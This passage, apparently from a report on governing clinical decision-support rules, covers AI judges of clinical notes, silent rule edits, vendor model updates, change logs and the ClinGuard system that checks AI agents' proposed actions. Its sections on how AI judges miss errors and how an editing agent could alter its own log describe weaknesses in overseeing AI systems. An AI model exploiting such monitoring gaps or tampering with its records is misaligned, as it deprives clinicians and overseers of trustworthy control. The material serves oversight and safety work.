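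That test was part of a larger programme run by Canvas Medical, which sells a record system to medical practices. Its agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a visit and drafts updates to the patient's chart. Before releasing a change, Canvas ran the new version on 823 cases, 736 of them from real visits. Twenty clinicians had spent 919 hours preparing the scoring, mostly writing a list of requirements for each case, weighted by importance. Each version wrote ten notes per case, and a language model scored them against the lists.

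Canvas tested seven versions. The first four, which included changes to the prompts and data structure, all had median scores between 83% and 84%. The median rose to about 95% with the fifth version, when Canvas switched to newer language models. Canvas's own engineering had therefore done little for the typical score. Weaker notes got worse between the first and third versions, which the median did not show. The 25th-percentile score fell from 54% to 50%.

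The programme shows that a company can test every change this way, at about $3,600 per version once the cases exist. It is weaker evidence that the tests kept harmful changes from patients. Canvas funded the work and its staff led the study, which doesn't include a pass mark or report that any version failed. Canvas also reused the same cases for all seven versions, so later versions could have improved partly by fitting those cases. The tests couldn't detect some faults. For example, users complained that they couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first.

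The scoring model also influenced the test used to evaluate it. Canvas accepted a clinician's list only if the model, using that list, scored the note the clinician thought best above the one they thought worst. Requirements the model couldn't assess were therefore less likely to enter the test.

### Checking the AI judge

An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. The sepsis rule doesn't need one, because ordinary software can compare its output with the stored answer. A tool like Penda's AI Consult is much harder to check automatically because it writes advice in sentences.

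Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, argue that a judge becomes part of the treatment once a team uses its scores to choose between versions. If the judge overlooks a type of error, the team will tend to keep versions that make it. Their example is a note that omits advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge passes such notes, the omission may become more common while the scores stay high.

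The closest evidence on whether AI-written tests share their author's mistakes comes from studies of AI judges of text, not tests of rules. A November 2026 review by Abou Mrad and colleagues cites a test in which eight judge designs could barely tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. In a study of advice about children, judges passed at least 89% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. The judges also agreed with one another more than with the doctors, so adding a second judge may not help much.

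A judge's results can also change when nobody has edited the system it grades. In an audit of AI note-writing tools, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want teams to freeze the judge's model and instructions before testing, and to treat a vendor's update as a new judge. After release, the team should regularly have the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded. Clinicians should also review random new cases, including ones the judge passed, because the fixed set may no longer represent current patients.

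The article recommends deciding whether to release an edited rule by directly comparing the old and new versions on cases that nobody used in development. The assessors should not know which version produced each output or how the judge scored it. These proposals still need testing, and 19 of the article's 66 references are preprints. But the main recommendation, that someone other than the judge should check a change the judge selected, follows from how selection works and doesn't depend on the exact error rates.

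### How laboratories re-test their release rules

Medical laboratories have long used software that sends out ordinary test results without a person reading them, and they re-test it more consistently than most hospitals re-test their alerts. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires them to check such programs at installation and after every change. The requirement covers the limits and operating rules for releasing results, according to CAP Today's *Few but notable* (2023). Laboratories must also keep an up-to-date record of the rules (Goodman and Sarewitz, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*, 2021). Rimac and colleagues recommend a further check at least once a year and a way to stop automatic release at any moment.

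*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a laboratory that first tested its rules on past records, including abnormal cases chosen to challenge them. It then ran the rules on separate computers that sent nothing to the hospital, while staff continued to check and release every result.

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter system at a Chinese laboratory group that releases about 80,000 reports a day automatically. Staff can't edit an existing rule. They have to delete it and write a new one, which starts as "pending verification". When the new rule applies to a real report, a technician checks whether it did what its author intended, and deletes it if it didn't.

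Once all the rules for a test have passed, the software counts the reports it would have released and that staff left unchanged. Automatic release begins when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000. If a reviewer corrects a report the software had approved and traces the error to a faulty or missing rule, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops.

Of 833 rules for 30 tests, 51 failed the first stage. Most failed because of human error, such as a misplaced capital letter that stopped a warning from appearing. In the second stage, six of the 30 tests needed new or different rules. For urea, for example, the range of results that the software would release was too wide.

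Jin and colleagues report more than 3.5 million automatic reports without a clinical complaint. That is reassuring, but doctors can't complain about errors they don't notice. Reviewers also see the software's result while they check a report, which could lead to automation bias. Even 3,000 reports without any errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.1%.

A hospital could also require each edited version to qualify for release again, but it could not use the same test of 3,000 consecutive clean outputs. With the threshold at 35, about six in ten sepsis warnings would be false even if the software worked as intended, so a count that restarted at each false alarm would never reach 3,000. The hospital could instead count warnings that fired when the written rule required them, and use patients' outcomes to judge separately whether the rule is worth having.

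## Silent edits and how they are found

A rule that passed every test before release can still change afterwards through a silent edit, one made without review or without notice. Such an edit can start in four ways:

- A builder deliberately changes a rule and skips the review, for example by raising the sepsis threshold after a complaint from one ward.
- A builder changes a rule by accident, perhaps after opening the wrong one.
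- Someone changes a thing the rule depends on, such as a drug code, a list of accepted values or another computer system. The text of the rule stays the same.
- A vendor changes a model, prompt or filter in a product the hospital uses, without telling the hospital.

A hospital can prevent many deliberate and accidental edits by limiting who may release a change to a rule. This limit doesn't help when the pharmacy renumbers a drug, because the person renumbering it may not know the rule exists.

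### Four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) used logs, source code and interviews to investigate four faults at this Boston hospital. They estimated the size of each fault by projecting how often the alert should have fired, based on periods when it worked normally and allowing for weekends and gradual growth in the number of alerts.

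| Alert | What changed | How long it lasted | How people noticed | Firings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A drug code | November 2009 to February 2013 | The alert failed to appear in a demonstration | 23,519 instead of 33,293 |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | The rule itself, apparently by accident | 850 days, from 2009 to 2011 | Researchers graphed past firings | About 176,700 missing |
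| All reminders | The record system's software, in an upgrade | A few days | Users complained | 1,240,017 instead of 380,835 |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A separate drug classification service | 19 days | Users complained | 94,343 instead of 24,751 |

Nobody knows how many patients these faults affected. Wright and colleagues counted firings, and one alert can fire several times for the same patient, even during a single visit. The number of patients is therefore probably much lower than the number of missing or extra alerts.

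The heart drug amiodarone can disturb the thyroid gland, so an alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have fired in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, the firing rate fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert to an audience, and it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The team corrected the rule the next day.

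The amiodarone fault prompted the team to graph the firing history of all 201 active alerts. The alert for lead testing in two-year-olds stood out because its firing had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout.

The cause was hard to find. Staff had to record every edit by hand in a separate database, which had no entry for this rule after 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had edited the rule, but because of a software fault, the team could not reconstruct the order or dates of the edits. The team finally had old backup tapes restored and compared versions of the rule. Someone had added two conditions, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should count. The software treated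 both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire.

Wright and colleagues suspect that the person meant to edit a different rule. If so, the tests afterwards would have covered that other rule, and nobody would have had a reason to check this one. Someone later repaired the alert by removing the two conditions, again without recording the change. The alert had been working again for more than a year when the researchers discovered that it had ever stopped.

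During an upgrade, programmers tidied the code that handles reminders so that variable names in one part would not clash with those in another. They did not intend to change any reminder. But over one weekend, reminders began to fire for the wrong patients, often several times each. A healthy two-month-old boy's record showed reminders for a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test. Many users reported the problem immediately.

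One alert recommends aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who aren't already taking one. The rule relied on a separate classification service to identify which drugs counted. After a server restart, a database fault made that service return an empty list, so the alert fired for everyone with the disease, including patients already on aspirin. Users complained almost at once, but the teams needed weeks to trace the cause.

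Only the lead rule's own text changed, so a reviewer checking the other three rules for edits would have found none.

### How common such faults are

Brigham and Women's had written its own record system, while most American hospitals buy theirs. So Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the executives, usually doctors, who oversee a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (the 93% that Albert reports) had seen decision support malfunction. Nineteen saw it at least once a year, and 11 of those saw it at least four times a year.

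Eighteen of the 29 respondents blamed malfunctions on upgrades of the record system, and 18 blamed changes to codes or data fields. Twelve mentioned someone switching a rule on or off by mistake. None were totally confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and only two were very confident.

The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to respond. It shows that the Boston hospital was not unusual, but 93% is a poor estimate for hospitals in general.

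The same group then collected cases from elsewhere. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in building the rule | 14 | A builder enters a minimum age of 10 instead of 16 |
| Error in the idea behind the rule | 11 | The expert leaves out a group of patients |
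| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of an epilepsy drug is missing from the rule's list |
| Defect in the record system | 10 | An import program scrambles diagnosis codes |
| Move between test and live systems | 7 | An unfinished rule goes live along with finished ones |
| New kind of value | 6 | The system starts storing weight in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Fault in an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working |
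| Message doesn't match the logic | 3 | The message gives a narrower reason than the one the rule uses |
| Rule switched on or off by mistake | 2 | A flu vaccine reminder stays off because the person who activates it is on leave |
| Shared part changed | 1 | A builder corrects a list of diagnoses for one rule and breaks another rule that uses it |

In 37 of the 68 cases, the rule was faulty from the day it went live, mostly because of failures in design or testing. In the other 31, the rule worked at first and broke later, so these cases are much closer to silent edits.

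Deliberate edits that skip review hardly appear in this evidence. They may be rare, or people may not tell researchers about them. At the Boston hospital, the hand-kept records sometimes differed from the rules actually running, so some staff must have changed rules without recording it. It is impossible to tell whether anyone had reviewed those changes.

### Why nobody misses a missing alert

One hospital in the collection used an outside service to judge whether scans were appropriate. A connection fault stopped the service's answers from reaching the record system for four days, and an alert that normally fired more than 1,000 times a day stopped firing. Nobody complained, and automated monitoring found the fault. By contrast, people complained almost immediately when the heart disease alert in Boston fired too often.

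An extra alert interrupts a clinician, who can see that it is wrong. A missing alert is harder to notice because the clinician must remember that it exists and recognise that this patient should have triggered it. A clinician who can do that reliably has little need of the alert. Partial faults are even harder to notice because the alert still appears for other patients, as the amiodarone alert would have done even for a doctor who knew it well.

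Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and they report wrong alerts far more readily than missing ones. In the collection, 33 rules fired when they shouldn't have and 18 didn't fire when they should have. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, because researchers never hear about many of those faults.

Even when users notice a fault, the people responsible for the system may not hear about it. At the Boston hospital, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the software developers and the safety and quality leaders. A button on each alert for reporting problems would help, but users couldn't use it to report an alert that failed to appear.

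### How long a fault takes to show

The alternative is to monitor how often the rule fires. The time needed to detect a fault this way depends on the rule's normal firing rate and how much that rate changes.

Take a rule that stops completely. If it normally fires m times on average in some period, and the firings are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none at all is:

P(no firings) = e^(−m)

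A rule that fires once a week on average has a 37% chance of staying silent for a week even when nothing is wrong. Over three weeks, the expected number of firings, m, is 3, and the chance of silence falls to about 5%. A hospital that wants that much confidence has to wait three weeks, or three months for a rule that fires once a month. For the scan alert, a few silent minutes in the middle of a working day would have been enough.

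A partial drop in a rule's firing rate takes longer to detect than a complete stop would. Suppose a rule that usually fires 20 times a day drops to 15. Random counts with an average of 20 have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. A count of 15 or lower occurs on about one normal day in six, so one such day means little. Over two weeks, the rule should fire 280 times, with a standard deviation of about 17. At 15 a day, it would fire only 210 times. That is more than four standard deviations too low, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 such periods.

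More generally, if a rule normally fires r times a day and loses d of those firings, the expected shortfall reaches three standard deviations after about:

days = 9 × r / d²

For the drop from 20 to 15, this gives about seven days. But the faulty rule's count also varies by chance, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would have only about a 50% chance of going off by then, and about a 90% chance after about two weeks.

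By this formula, small faults take a long time to detect. In an earlier example, a faulty drug list silenced the sepsis warning for 5% of the patients who should have triggered it. If the warning normally fires 20 times a day and the fault removes one firing, the shortfall takes 180 days to reach three standard deviations, and an alarm becomes reasonably certain only after about a year. The number of patients will have changed by more than 5% in that time. A test using a stored patient with eye drops would reveal the same fault the next time someone ran it.

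Real firing rates also vary for reasons the formula ignores, such as weekends and flu seasons, and they can rise without anyone editing anything. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. At one hospital, alerts increased slightly over the years, although the conditions were no more common and the models ranked patients about as well as before. Nurses there also got more false alarms, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient. The other hospital saw no such increase.

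Checking more rules also produces more false alarms. If a hospital checks 200 rules every day and investigates any count that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will investigate ten rules a day that are working properly. With limits at three standard deviations in either direction, the figure falls to about one every two days. A hospital that lets AI systems add hundreds of rules will need either more investigators or stricter limits, which slow detection.

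### Published detectors and their false alarms

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) studied five years of firings from 226 alerts at a hospital in Portland, Oregon, that uses Epic. One researcher looked at a graph of each alert's firings and picked out 21 alerts that seemed odd. The team found that four were malfunctions and eight had innocent explanations, but could not explain the other nine.

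Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions:

- An alert steered doctors who ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin towards a standard set of orders. It fired when a doctor chose a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance put the real drug on the list, doctors chose that instead, and firings fell from between 60 and 100 a month to fewer than ten.
- A flu vaccine reminder stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally activated it was on leave both times.
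- An alert about missing heights in a blood cancer clinic, where staff need the height to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when someone retired the clinic's entry in the record system. Such entries exist mainly for scheduling and billing, so they can disappear without any visible change to the clinic.
- Someone edited a heart disease alert so that more drugs would silence it. The alert should have fired less often, but its rate at least doubled the same day. Nobody could explain why, or why the rate later fell again.

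The heart disease edit is the clearest example of why it helps to check a rule's firing rate right after release. A builder who expected fewer alerts and saw twice as many would have known within days that something was wrong.

Kassakian and colleagues also tested control charts, a method from factory quality control. Each chart shows a rule's average firing rate with limits above and below it. It raises an alarm if one count is more than three standard deviations from the average, or if a less extreme pattern persists, such as eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. The method needs a stable history, which only 154 of the 226 rules had.

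The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd-looking alerts they could be used on, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 alerts that had looked normal, so the positive predictive value was 29%. Both figures measure how well the charts agreed with one expert's visual judgment, not how well they found real malfunctions. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts were confirmed malfunctions. The true number could be higher, because the team did not investigate the 44 and could not explain nine of the other 18. Even so, 62 flagged alerts in five years is about one a month, few enough for a hospital to investigate.

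Faults in a live system need to be found without waiting for years of data. In *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht present a detector that checks for changes every day. It first removes the weekly pattern, so that normally low Saturday counts aren't mistaken for a fault. Then, for each day in the past two weeks, it calculates how much better two averages, one before that day and one after, fit the counts than a single average does. If the improvement exceeds a limit, the detector raises an alarm. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection.

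The team tested the detector on 22 known changes in 14 rules. Its average delay across all possible limits was 0.32 days, compared with 0.62 for the best older method and 1.88 for random guessing. These averages make every method look better than it would in practice, because they include limits so low that a false alarm would occur on most days, so the differences between methods are more useful than the delays themselves. When the researchers artificially halved a rule's firing rate, the detector's average delay was 0.57 days, compared with 2.36 for random guessing. When they cut the rate by a sixth, the detector did little better than guessing, with an average delay of 1.89 days compared with 2.19.

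A two-week window is also badly suited to a fault like the amiodarone one, because the rate hardly changed in any two weeks. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites an earlier comparison in which six statistical methods all found the known malfunctions they were tested on. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a hospital would have to investigate to find an unknown malfunction.

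### Watching what goes into the rule

Another approach is to monitor the codes a rule depends on. Analysts found the epilepsy drug fault this way. The rule suggested a yearly blood test for patients on carbamazepine, which is sold under several brand names. An analyst saw prescriptions of one brand on the rule's list drop suddenly and found that doctors had switched to a new brand that nobody had added to the list.

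The same check would probably have exposed the amiodarone fault within weeks. New prescriptions under code 40 must have stopped in November 2009, a year before the fault could have affected the firing rate. A hospital can also have software list every rule that uses a code before anyone changes that code. Wright and colleagues recommend such tools, and they also recommend monitoring any outside service that rules rely on.

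They also recommend retesting existing rules in the live system after any change to decision support and after major upgrades. Kassakian and colleagues object that other parts of the record system change too often for staff to retest every rule each time. Automatic tests weaken that objection, since software can re-run the regression cases overnight. But a test that reuses a stored patient can miss a changed drug code, because a record that still listed amiodarone under code 40 would have triggered the alert every night for three years. To catch the change, the test has to place a new order from the current drug list, as a doctor would. Some organisations in the collection of 68 cases also forbid testing in the live system, where several of the faults first appeared.

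Clinicians' comments when they dismiss an alert are another source of evidence, though they can't reveal an alert that never appeared. At one site, doctors kept dismissing a suggestion to give insulin with comments such as "Patient already received insulin", which pointed to an error in how the rule looked for earlier doses. Comments can also reveal a change outside the software, such as the end of compulsory masks, which made Mayo Clinic's isolation alert misfire. Al Wahsh and colleagues list changes in policy, workflow and clinical recommendations among the causes of malfunctions, alongside software releases.

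Investigators still have to find the cause of an anomaly after they detect it. In Portland, nine odd-looking alerts remain unexplained, partly because saving an edited rule overwrote the previous version. Kassakian and colleagues think most of them would have been easier to explain within days of the change, and a complete change record would have helped even years later.

### When the vendor changes the model

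A tool like Penda's AI Consult depends on a language model that another company runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) examines what such companies disclose. The paper calls an update silent if it makes a real difference to how the system behaves towards its users and the company doesn't announce it publicly. The study covers general AI services that any business can use but no hospital or medical products, so the hospital examples below are hypothetical.

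| Layer | What can change | Possible effect in a hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model's weights, or the numerical precision at which it runs | Visits near the border between yellow and red change colour |
| System | Hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools, or the choice of which model answers | A new filter blocks advice about an overdose |
| Surface | Differences between the company's chatbot and the interface that other software uses | Clinicians approve answers in the chatbot, but the hospital's tool gives different ones |

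Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on up to 29 questions about public documentation. The average score was 44% of the maximum. All nine use model names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that always refers to the same version. Eight publish a list of changes. At most four of them describe changes in how an existing model behaves, and only two point out changes relevant to safety.

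Seven of the nine companies publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now in use is the one the company measured. A hospital that chose a model because of its published test results therefore can't check that it is still using that model.

A tool can change while its settings stay the same. Over nineteen months, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases. These were not silent updates by the study's definition, because DeepSeek documented them. But a hospital tool set to use that name would have changed each time, and if nobody at the hospital read the release notes, every change would have been a silent edit.

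The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often companies make silent changes. One person did the scoring, although the co-author checked the evidence behind it. A hospital's contract may also promise private notice, which a study of public documents would miss. The findings do show that public documentation alone is not enough.

A hospital can reduce the risk by choosing a fixed version of a model where the company offers one, although the company may still change filters or hidden instructions. Companies also retire fixed versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until September 10, so hospitals using the same model could have had different deadlines for replacing it. Better guarantees are technically possible. For example, the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed model by a code calculated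 from its contents, so a customer can confirm that the model is identical to the one it tested.

The hospital can also test for changes itself, for example by sending the same 200 stored visits to its language model every night and comparing the colours with the previous night's. Language models vary from run to run, so the hospital first needs to know how many colours usually change when nothing else has. If the usual number is four, twelve or more changes would occur by chance on only about one night in a thousand, so such a night is worth investigating. The 200 visits should include rare emergencies, because a change that affects only those would otherwise barely affect the count.

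Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar test for the companies, which would have to update their documentation when answers to a fixed set of questions drift too far. They warn that a company might keep its answers to the known questions stable while others drift. This is less likely with a hospital's private collection of visits. However, six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of use, either directly or through clauses about competing products. A hospital that checks its own tool is not an obvious target of such clauses, but it would be wise to write permission for the nightly test into the contract.

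## Recording changes and telling users

A nightly test can reveal that a tool's behaviour has changed, but someone still has to work out what changed, why, and which patients it affected. For the lead-test alert in Boston, this required restoring backup tapes. The system kept an automatic log of edits, but Wright and colleagues learned of the log only by reading the system's source code. In Portland, Kassakian and colleagues searched the alerts' build records, the analysts' work logs and the hospital's change notices, and still could not explain nine of their 21 odd-looking alerts.

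Rule-writing software has often made record keeping needlessly hard. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* found that most tools at Partners, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, could not produce reports on their own rules. Staff managed reports on reminders in a separate database.

### What a change record holds

A good change record lets someone who wasn't involved work out, months later, why a patient did or didn't get a warning. It needs the exact version of everything that could have affected the output: the rule, the threshold, the code lists, the risk model and any prompt. Code lists are easy to forget, but they caused several of the medication-route faults that Wright and colleagues collected.

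The record also has to include the reasons for the decision. It should keep the AI's original proposal separate from the human edits, so the hospital can later check whether reviewers improve proposals or just pass them on unchanged.

Here is a complete record for the raised threshold in the hypothetical sepsis rule. It assumes that the hospital acted on the replay's result for the cancer ward. A real record would give names as well as job titles.

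| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | Sepsis warning, version 14, replacing version 13 |
| AI's original proposal | February 2, 2026: "Raise the threshold from 25 to 35 on all wards to reduce false alarms." |
| Source of the proposal | Language model, fixed version from November 2025; prompt 6 (full text attached), which included the 2025 alert log and no guidelines |
| Human edit 1 | February 9, cancer doctor: keep 25 on the cancer ward. Reason: 36 of the 80 patients who would lose the warning there had sepsis. |
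| Human edit 2 | February 10, ward nurse: show the score in the warning. Reason: nurses can't tell a borderline score from a high one. |
| Threshold | 35, but 25 on the cancer ward (previously 25 everywhere) |
| Risk model | Version 2.1, unchanged |
| Prompt used when the rule runs | None |
| Code lists | Antibiotics 9 and routes 4, both unchanged; cancer ward codes 1, new |
| Replay | 10,000 patients: 970 lose the warning, including 64 with sepsis, and nobody gains it. Sepsis cases found fall from 400 to 336 of 500, and warnings from 61 to 29 a day. |
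| Chart review | Of the 64 with sepsis, staff had already recognised the infection in 41. A random 300 of the other 906 showed no missed sepsis. |
| Regression cases | All 10 pass. The clinical approver changed the answer for patient 2 and raised the scores of patients 3 to 6 to 35. |
| Shadow running | February 12 to 25: 25 warnings a day, probably an undercount because staff were still acting on the old warnings |
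| Approvers | February 27: sepsis committee (clinical) and a senior informatician who did not build the edit (technical) |
| Release | March 3, 10:00, by a second builder, on half of the medical and surgical wards, chosen at random; April 7, 10:00, on the rest |
| Rollback | To version 13 if patients get antibiotics more than 30 minutes later than on the comparison wards |
| Notice | March 2, to nurses and doctors on the first wards; April 6, to the rest |

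The chart review found that for 23 of the patients with sepsis, the old warning might have been the first sign that anyone noticed. The committee decided that about 900 fewer false alarms were worth that risk. A later reader can disagree with the decision because the numbers are recorded.

The entry on regression cases records a problem with the test for Patient 5, who was using antibiotic eye drops and had a score of 25. At the new threshold, this patient would get no warning whether or not the eye-drop fault had returned, so the test would always pass. Raising the score to 35 allows the test to detect the fault again.

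The exception depends on the new list of ward codes. If someone retires the cancer ward's entry in the record system, as happened to the blood cancer clinic in Portland, patients there could be moved to the higher threshold without warning.

### Reconstructing one patient's warning

Suppose a surgical patient dies of sepsis in June, and the family asks why no warning appeared. The change record shows that version 14 was running on that ward. If the patient's score peaked at 31, version 13 would have produced a warning and version 14 would not.

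The reviewer can say this only if the hospital also stored the score. Recalculating it in June could give a different number, because some blood results may have reached the record late or developers may have retrained the model since. The hospital therefore needs a second log that records the result of every check, the values the software used and the version of the rule. The log has to include checks that produced no warning, since the family is asking about those.

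*Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) describes 96 billing rules at a hospital in Goyang, South Korea. The rules check diagnosis codes against the criteria of the agency that reviews claims. When the agency revises a criterion, staff record the reason and keep the earlier version. For each patient, the software stores whether the patient met each condition in a rule and the values used to determine this.

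In its first year, the Korean system evaluated 17,138 diagnoses or hospital stays and flagged 576 for review, of which coders confirmed 50 as errors. Existing staff built and ran it without an additional budget. That suggests detailed records are affordable, although Shin and Hwang measured coding errors and did not test whether anyone could reconstruct an old decision. Their rules also run only once a night, whereas a sepsis score that arrives every fifteen minutes means 96 checks per patient per day.

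### Comparing text and comparing behaviour

A text comparison puts the old and new versions of a rule side by side and marks what someone typed. A behaviour comparison runs both versions on the same patients and lists those whose output changed, as a replay does. The two can give very different impressions of the same edit:

| Edit to the sepsis rule | Text comparison | Behaviour comparison on 10,000 patients |
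| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold from 25 to 35 on all wards | One character | 1,050 patients lose the warning |
| Clearer explanation below the warning | A whole paragraph | Nobody gains or loses the warning |
| Eye drops added to the list of routes that count | No change in the rule | Patients using antibiotic eye drops lose the warning |
| "Call a doctor" becomes "start antibiotics" | A few words | Nobody gains or loses the warning |

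The one-character edit matters more than the rewritten paragraph because it changes the number that the software compares with every patient's score. Changing "25 or higher" to "above 25" is almost as small an edit, but it removes the warning for every patient who scores exactly 25.

A behaviour comparison can also miss changes. In the last row, the same patients get a warning, but its instructions to nurses have changed and may now be dangerous. A replay also can't show how a change affects kinds of patients who are missing from the past records. Approvers therefore need both comparisons.

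The heart disease alert in Portland shows that the text of an edit can be misleading on its own. Anyone reading that edit would have predicted fewer alerts, but the number increased. Kassakian and colleagues also could not find out why the edit was made, which is a good argument for making the reason a compulsory field.

### Logs that the editor cannot alter

People can add entries to an append-only log but can't change or delete existing ones. They correct a mistake by adding a new entry, and the original stays visible alongside the correction.

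The person who edited a rule should not be able to alter its log, because they may have the strongest reason to. After a patient dies, a builder could be tempted to record a test that nobody ran or to improve the stated reason for the edit. An honest builder could also destroy evidence by tidying old entries. The same restriction should apply to an AI agent that edits rules, particularly if people judge the agent by its record.

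A hash chain can reveal tampering with the log. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and an automatic check finds the mismatch.

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) use this kind of hash chain in *ClinGuard*. They note that a person with full control of the system could replace the whole chain and the software that checks it, or delete the most recent entries. They therefore also require storage that can't be overwritten, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest hash to an outside witness. They see no need for a blockchain within one hospital, because the participants already share an administrator.

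A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false when someone wrote it, or that an edit was never logged. Release software can prevent the second problem by refusing any edit that lacks a complete record. ClinGuard similarly blocks every action it can't log. For a sepsis rule, the hospital should exempt the emergency off switch from this requirement, so that staff can still turn off a dangerous rule when logging fails.

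### What ClinGuard tested

ClinGuard is a design from Duke University for supervising AI agents that arrange patients' care, for example by sending a referral to a nursing facility. Its software checks each action the agent proposes against the hospital's written policies, then approves the action, sends it back, blocks it or passes it to a person.

A registry stores each policy with an identifier, a version number, an owner, approvers and a set of tests. It also keeps change logs and a way to roll back each policy. For every adjustable threshold, it records the value and permitted range, the units it applies to, the cases that clinicians reviewed, the reason for the choice, the approver and the date of the last recalibration. Each decision the software makes is linked to the exact policy versions used to make it.

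Before a changed policy takes effect, the hospital has to re-run stored cases under it. Someone must review the actions that the change would newly block, and a named person must approve those it would newly allow. Newly allowed actions get the stricter check because allowing too much is the greater danger for an agent that sends referrals. For a sepsis warning, the stricter check should apply to patients who would lose the warning.

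Wu and colleagues tested much less than they designed. They ran the software on synthetic patients and past hospital records, but not on live patients. They inserted five kinds of fault into the agent's proposals, such as a made-up policy number or outdated patient information. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital records. The results show that the checks work as designed, but the team derived the faults from those same checks, so real errors could be harder to catch.

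Speed is no reason to leave out a tamper-evident log. Adding an entry to the log took less than 0.05 milliseconds even with 100,000 entries already in the chain, and verifying all 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second.

The paper reports no test of the registry's change process or of rolling back a policy. In the main test, none of the 674 proposals reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, and the check for human sign-offs was never used. A trial at Duke is planned, but Duke has applied for a patent on the methods, naming three of the researchers as inventors, so an evaluation by another hospital would be especially useful.

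### When experience with a tool goes out of date

Complete records don't help a nurse who doesn't know the rule has changed. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for one form of this problem, in which expert users can't say why a model now gives a different output for the same input.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) develops the argument through an invented stroke-triage tool. The tool reads brain scans and facts such as the patient's age and the time symptoms began. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring them. Doctors have only minutes to decide, so they rely on what they have learned about the tool over eight months, including when to doubt it.

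Then a software upgrade changes the hospital network's scanners, and the vendor retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its advice flips more often in borderline cases. The update stays within the limits regulators approved, so the vendor does not have to seek a new assessment.

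An update can make a tool more accurate and still lead to worse decisions, because doctors may not know where the new version fails. Suppose the old version is wrong for 10 patients in 100, and doctors know its weak spots well enough to catch 8 of the errors. The new version is wrong for only 8, but in situations where doctors don't expect errors, so they catch only 2. The number of wrong decisions rises from 2 to 6. Hatherley cites a 2019 study by Bansal and colleagues in which updates caused sharp drops in the joint performance of people and AI. Performance recovered as users learned the new version, but patients treated in the meantime would have been affected by the drop.

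One objection is that doctors already cope with colleagues who change their minds and guidelines that change with little explanation. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague for reasons, and that one model can influence far more decisions than one colleague. This reply is stronger for retrained models than for simple edits. Nurses who know that the sepsis threshold has moved to 35 understand the change completely, but even a nurse who knows that developers have retrained the risk score may not be able to say why a patient's score fell.

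Developers can also limit how much an update disrupts. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

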